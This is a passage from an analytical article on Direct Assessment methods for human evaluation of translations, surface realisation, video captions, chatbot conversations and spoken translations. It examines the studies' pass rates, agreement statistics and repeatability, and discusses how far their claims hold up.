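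Marking more errors does not necessarily make ratings more accurate, since stricter raters would also mark more. Still, a typical pair of the new ESA raters agreed on 59% of the errors, so they were not marking at random. With three raters per segment instead of one, the number of clusters stayed the same and the ranking moved slightly closer to RATE's.

RATE's professionals earned double the hourly wage and took more than twice as long as the new ESA raters, so each segment cost about five times as much. For that money, the researchers got one more cluster and separate scores for accuracy and fluency:

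| | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

The human translation and Dubformer's system have nearly the same average score. The separate scores show that the system was more accurate and the human translation was in better Russian.

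## Direct Assessment of other generated text

DA's slider and standardised scores work for any kind of text. When the output is not a translation, researchers have to decide what the rater compares it with, which statement the rater judges, and how to produce something that is certainly worse:

| Output | Compared with | The rater judges | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Reference or source | Meaning | Copy with words missing or replaced |
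| Sentence built from a grammatical structure | Original sentence | Meaning and, separately, readability | Damaged copy, as for translation |
| Video caption | The video | How well the caption describes it | Human caption with words from another caption |
| Chatbot conversation | Nothing | Several qualities of the conversation | Chatbot that gives random, garbled replies |

### Sentences built from grammatical structures

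In *surface realisation*, a system receives the dictionary forms of a sentence's words and the grammatical links between them, but not their order, and has to write the sentence. Researchers create the inputs by taking real sentences apart, so the original sentence can serve as the reference. Comparing outputs with a reference is fairer here than in translation, because the system starts with most of the reference's words and a good output is less likely to use different ones.

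*The First Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR’18)* (Mille, Belz and colleagues, 2018) used WMT's method for English, French and Spanish. Only 31% of the Mechanical Turk workers passed quality control. The figure was 48% in *The Third Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR’20)* (Mille, Belz and colleagues, 2020).

Workers rated meaning and readability in separate tasks, and a system's results could differ between the two. In 2020, a system built on the language model GPT-2 came last of 13 for meaning on English web texts but was in the top cluster for readability. When it had to rebuild "Will it not also be grandiose in its way?", it produced "It will also be n't in its way;", which leaves out "grandiose".

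The organisers also had workers rate the readability of the original sentences, which shows how high a score a system could reasonably get. The best English system averaged 75.7 on web texts and 86.3 on Wikipedia. The human originals differed by a similar amount, averaging 75.7 and 87.4.

In 2018, a second group of raters scored the English outputs. They were experienced evaluators at Google who used a similar screen, with a simpler check for consistency. They put all eight systems in the same order as the crowd workers for both questions. The correlations between the two groups' system scores were between 0.985 and 0.997. These are some of the meaning scores:

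| System | Crowd: raw | Crowd: z-score | Experts: raw | Experts: z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSU (1st) | 86.9 | 0.369 | 86.1 | 0.479 |
| ADAPT (2nd) | 85.5 | 0.314 | 83.8 | 0.394 |
| Tilburg (3rd) | 84.8 | 0.291 | 81.8 | 0.308 |
| NILC (4th) | 84.2 | 0.280 | 78.8 | 0.219 |
| IIT-BHU (8th) | 67.0 | −0.312 | 52.0 | −0.640 |

This is the best evidence that DA works outside translation, because the raters, the platform and the quality control all differed. The order was fairly easy to find, though, since BLEU also correlated above 0.95 with the crowd's scores for both questions in all three languages.

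The experts separated the systems much more clearly than the crowd workers did. The gap between first and fourth place was 0.26 standard deviations in the experts' scores and 0.09 in the crowd workers'. Because their gap was about a third as large, the crowd workers would need eight or nine times as many ratings to separate OSU from NILC as reliably. Individual experts were not especially consistent, though, since their raw scores correlated at 0.75 for meaning and 0.66 for readability when they scored the same item twice.

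In 2020 the organisers had new workers re-rate outputs from two of the 2019 systems. Outputs that had been in different clusters kept their order, but this is a weak test because there were only two or three old outputs per language. Most of the old outputs' z-scores fell, probably because they now appeared beside stronger competitors.

### Video captions

A video has no single correct caption. One person might write "a baby crawls across a carpet" and another "a dog copies a baby", and a rater who had only the first caption could reasonably mark down the second. In *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017) therefore had raters watch each video and then score how adequately the caption described what happened in it. The clips lasted about six seconds and came from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video analysis systems.

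For the control items, the researchers took human captions and replaced a run of words in the middle with words from another video's caption. In a caption of 9 to 15 words, for instance, they replaced four. They tested whether each worker scored the damaged captions significantly lower than the intact ones. Of 90 workers, 72 (80%) passed, and all 72 were also consistent on repeat items.

This pass rate is much higher than for translation, but the test was easier. It did not account for how much a worker's scores varied on repeat items. The intact captions were also written by people, whose captions averaged 88.2, so damaging them could lower the score much further than damaging a poor translation could.

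The test also doesn't show that workers watched the videos. "A man rides a horse along the beach" might become "A man rides in the kitchen the beach", which a worker could easily tell is wrong without watching the video. Pairing an intact caption with the wrong video would be a better check.

The researchers evaluated one entry from each of five teams, for about US$22 per system:

| | Raw mean | Mean z-score |
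|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 88.2 | 0.895 |
| Sheffield | 66.2 | 0.303 |
| MediaMill | 49.0 | −0.129 |
| INF | 42.9 | −0.278 |
| DCU | 41.3 | −0.314 |
| NII | 37.7 | −0.423 |

Every difference was significant except the one between INF and DCU. Sheffield ranked last on METEOR, an automatic metric that compares the words of a caption with those of a human-written one. When Graham and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation, the two sets of z-scores correlated at 0.997.

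Such a high correlation says less about the raters than it seems to. If the systems' true means have variance S², and random error adds variance E² to the means in each run, two runs should correlate at about

r = S² / (S² + E²)

The five systems' means have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. Comparing raw scores with z-scores suggests that a typical worker's ratings had a standard deviation of about 38 points, but each system had about 1,300 ratings, so the error in its mean was only about 1 point. The formula therefore gives a correlation of 100/101, or 0.99. If the systems' means had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same workers and number of ratings would give a correlation of only about 0.8.

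### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can reply to a message in many good ways, so comparing its replies with a prepared answer makes little sense. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had each worker chat with a bot about a topic of their choice, send at least ten messages, and then rate that conversation, which no one else saw.

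Workers used the slider to show how far they agreed with seven statements. Five were favourable: the conversation was interesting, it was fun, and the chatbot was consistent, fluent and stayed on topic. The other two were that the chatbot was repetitive and that it was obviously not a person. The researchers reversed the scores for these two, standardised all the scores and averaged the seven. Weighting the statements equally is a choice that can't be derived from the ratings.

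Researchers couldn't damage a copy of a live conversation, so they built a degraded chatbot for quality control. It picked replies at random from other dialogues and replaced some of the words in each. When a user wrote that they didn't like travelling, it answered "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school." Each task contained five ordinary chatbots and the degraded one, in random order. Workers passed if they rated the degraded chatbot significantly lower than the others. The tasks had no repeat items because a live conversation can't be repeated, so the test checked whether workers paid attention but not whether their ratings were consistent.

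People who passed the test made more effort. They typed a median of 63 words per conversation, compared with 48 for those who failed, even though the test used only ratings.

Ji and colleagues ran the evaluation twice on ten chatbots. In the first run 69.5% of workers passed quality control, and in the second 56.0% did. The overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.646 for seeming robotic to 0.960 for fluency. In a third run the researchers set the topics, and the overall scores correlated with the first run's at 0.984, so letting workers choose the topics evidently did little harm to the results.

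Part of this agreement comes from four weak chatbots that scored far below the other six in both runs. Among the better six, the published scores correlate at about 0.82. Significance at the 0.05 level was the same in both runs for only 82% of the pairs of chatbots, with 8 of the 45 pairs changing.

The tests probably also overstated the certainty of the results. Each chatbot had about 750 ratings in the first run, but they came from only about 107 conversations, with seven ratings each. If ratings of the same conversation correlate at 0.3, those 750 ratings provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

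#### The 2024 contest

Graham, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat*, used the same method for a contest called SCI-CHAT. Workers discussed set topics from a podcast, such as "What's the point of nostalgia?", with three contest entries and four existing chatbots. They rated whether each conversation was intelligent, interesting, informative, fluent, credible, inconsistent, incoherent and repetitive. Each system received 1,088 ratings. One existing chatbot beat the rest, the next five systems tied, and one contest entry came last.

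Only 17.64% of the 476 workers passed. The test should have been easier than in 2022, because each task included more chatbots and more ratings, so the workers had probably become less careful.

A low pass rate also makes the remaining ratings less trustworthy. Suppose all careful workers pass and 5% of careless ones pass by luck. If 17.64% of workers pass, then only about 13% of all workers were careful, and about a quarter of those who passed were careless. If 69.5% pass, only about 2% of those who passed were careless.

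Oddly, an entry based on Mistral, a much larger and newer language model, scored below three of the older chatbots, though it was statistically tied with two of them. Its developers had trained it further on podcast transcripts, which may have made it worse. Careless rating would also have narrowed the differences between scores. Graham and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation, so there is no way to tell what caused the result.

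### Rating side by side

All of these evaluations collect a separate score for each output or conversation. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested whether people agree more when they see several outputs together. It used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured facts into sentences, and three crowd workers rated each output.

The workers used one of three methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was *magnitude estimation*, in which a worker sees an example sentence with a fixed score and gives an output that seems twice as good twice the score. The third, RankME, uses magnitude estimation but shows the competing outputs together. The researchers measured agreement with the intra-class correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they don't agree at all:

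| Each question in a separate task | Naturalness | Overall quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale, one output at a time | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation, one output at a time | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| RankME, outputs together | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Raters agreed most when they saw the outputs together, which counts against DA's practice of rating each output in isolation. But the advantage was large only for naturalness, and even there RankME could not separate any of the three systems. On overall quality, RankME separated all three, while magnitude estimation alone left the top two tied. The reverse was true for informativeness. Seeing the outputs together therefore improved agreement between raters, as it later did in contrastive ESA, but did not clearly improve the rankings.

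It doesn't test DA itself either, because none of its methods had a 0-to-100 slider or hidden control items. Novikova and colleagues use "direct assessment" for any method that scores one output at a time.

The results support DA's practice of asking each question in a separate task. When workers answered all three questions on one screen, agreement on overall quality was only 0.02 to 0.22. Their scores for naturalness and quality were also correlated, at 0.54 on the six-point scale, but this correlation disappeared in separate tasks.

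The outputs of the three systems came from a contest, the E2E NLG Challenge. Its organisers used RankME to evaluate the 20 main entries and a baseline, showing five outputs on each screen. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), they considered relative ranking more reliable for a contest than scoring each system directly.

### Translations read aloud

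People often hear machine translations, for example from a phone, instead of reading them. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) tested whether hearing a translation changes its rating. The study used output from nine German-to-English systems and a human translation, all from WMT 2022. One group of Mechanical Turk workers read the output beside a written reference, as in ordinary DA. Another group read the reference but heard the output in a synthetic voice. About 19% of the first group and 20% of the second passed quality control.

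The rankings changed in several places:

| | WMT's official DA | New ratings, text | New ratings, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMT | 10th | 3rd | 1st |
| Online-G | 4th | 6th | 2nd |
| Online-W | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Lan-Bridge | 1st | 9th | 9th |
| Human translation | 6th | 10th | 10th |

Online-G gained the most from speech. In text it was not significantly better than any other system, but in speech it was significantly better than four. Online-W dropped from beating six systems in text to beating one in speech.

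Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that the rhythm and expression in speech help listeners notice unnatural translations. They write that speech was substantially better than text for detecting differences between systems. But their tables show significant differences between systems in 23 of 45 pairs for speech and 21 for text, and the speech group supplied 14% more ratings.

Chance explains the changes at least as well. Excluding the human translation, 12 pairs differed significantly in text and 14 in speech, but only five differed significantly in both. Drawing 12 and 14 pairs at random from the 36 would produce an overlap of four or five. The ratings were not pure noise, however, because in each of the five shared pairs the same system scored higher in both text and speech, and no significant result was reversed.

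The systems' scores were also very close. In WMT's official scores, the ten entries' mean z-scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The new evaluation had about 450 ratings per entry, so each mean had a typical error of about 0.05. By the formula used for the video captions, two runs would correlate at about 0.4 even if only the raters changed.

The researchers repeated the speech evaluation and found only a weak correlation between the two runs. They report that this correlation was slightly higher than for text, but they compared it with the correlation between text and speech ratings. They did not compare two runs of the text evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that speech ratings are more repeatable than text ratings.

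### Independent checks

Yvette Graham, DA's lead designer, co-authored all the studies here that apply DA to sentences, captions, chatbots and speech, so none of them is an independent reproduction. The repeated runs for captions and chatbots used the same instructions and the same crowdsourcing site, so any error the workers shared would appear in both runs and raise the correlation between them.

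Google's evaluators, the closest thing to an outside check, confirm that crowd workers can rank clearly different systems by how well a sentence matches an original. No comparable group has checked the caption or chatbot rankings, where raters have no reference text and more freedom to decide what counts as good. Anyone who repeats those evaluations will at least need different raters, because Mechanical Turk has closed.
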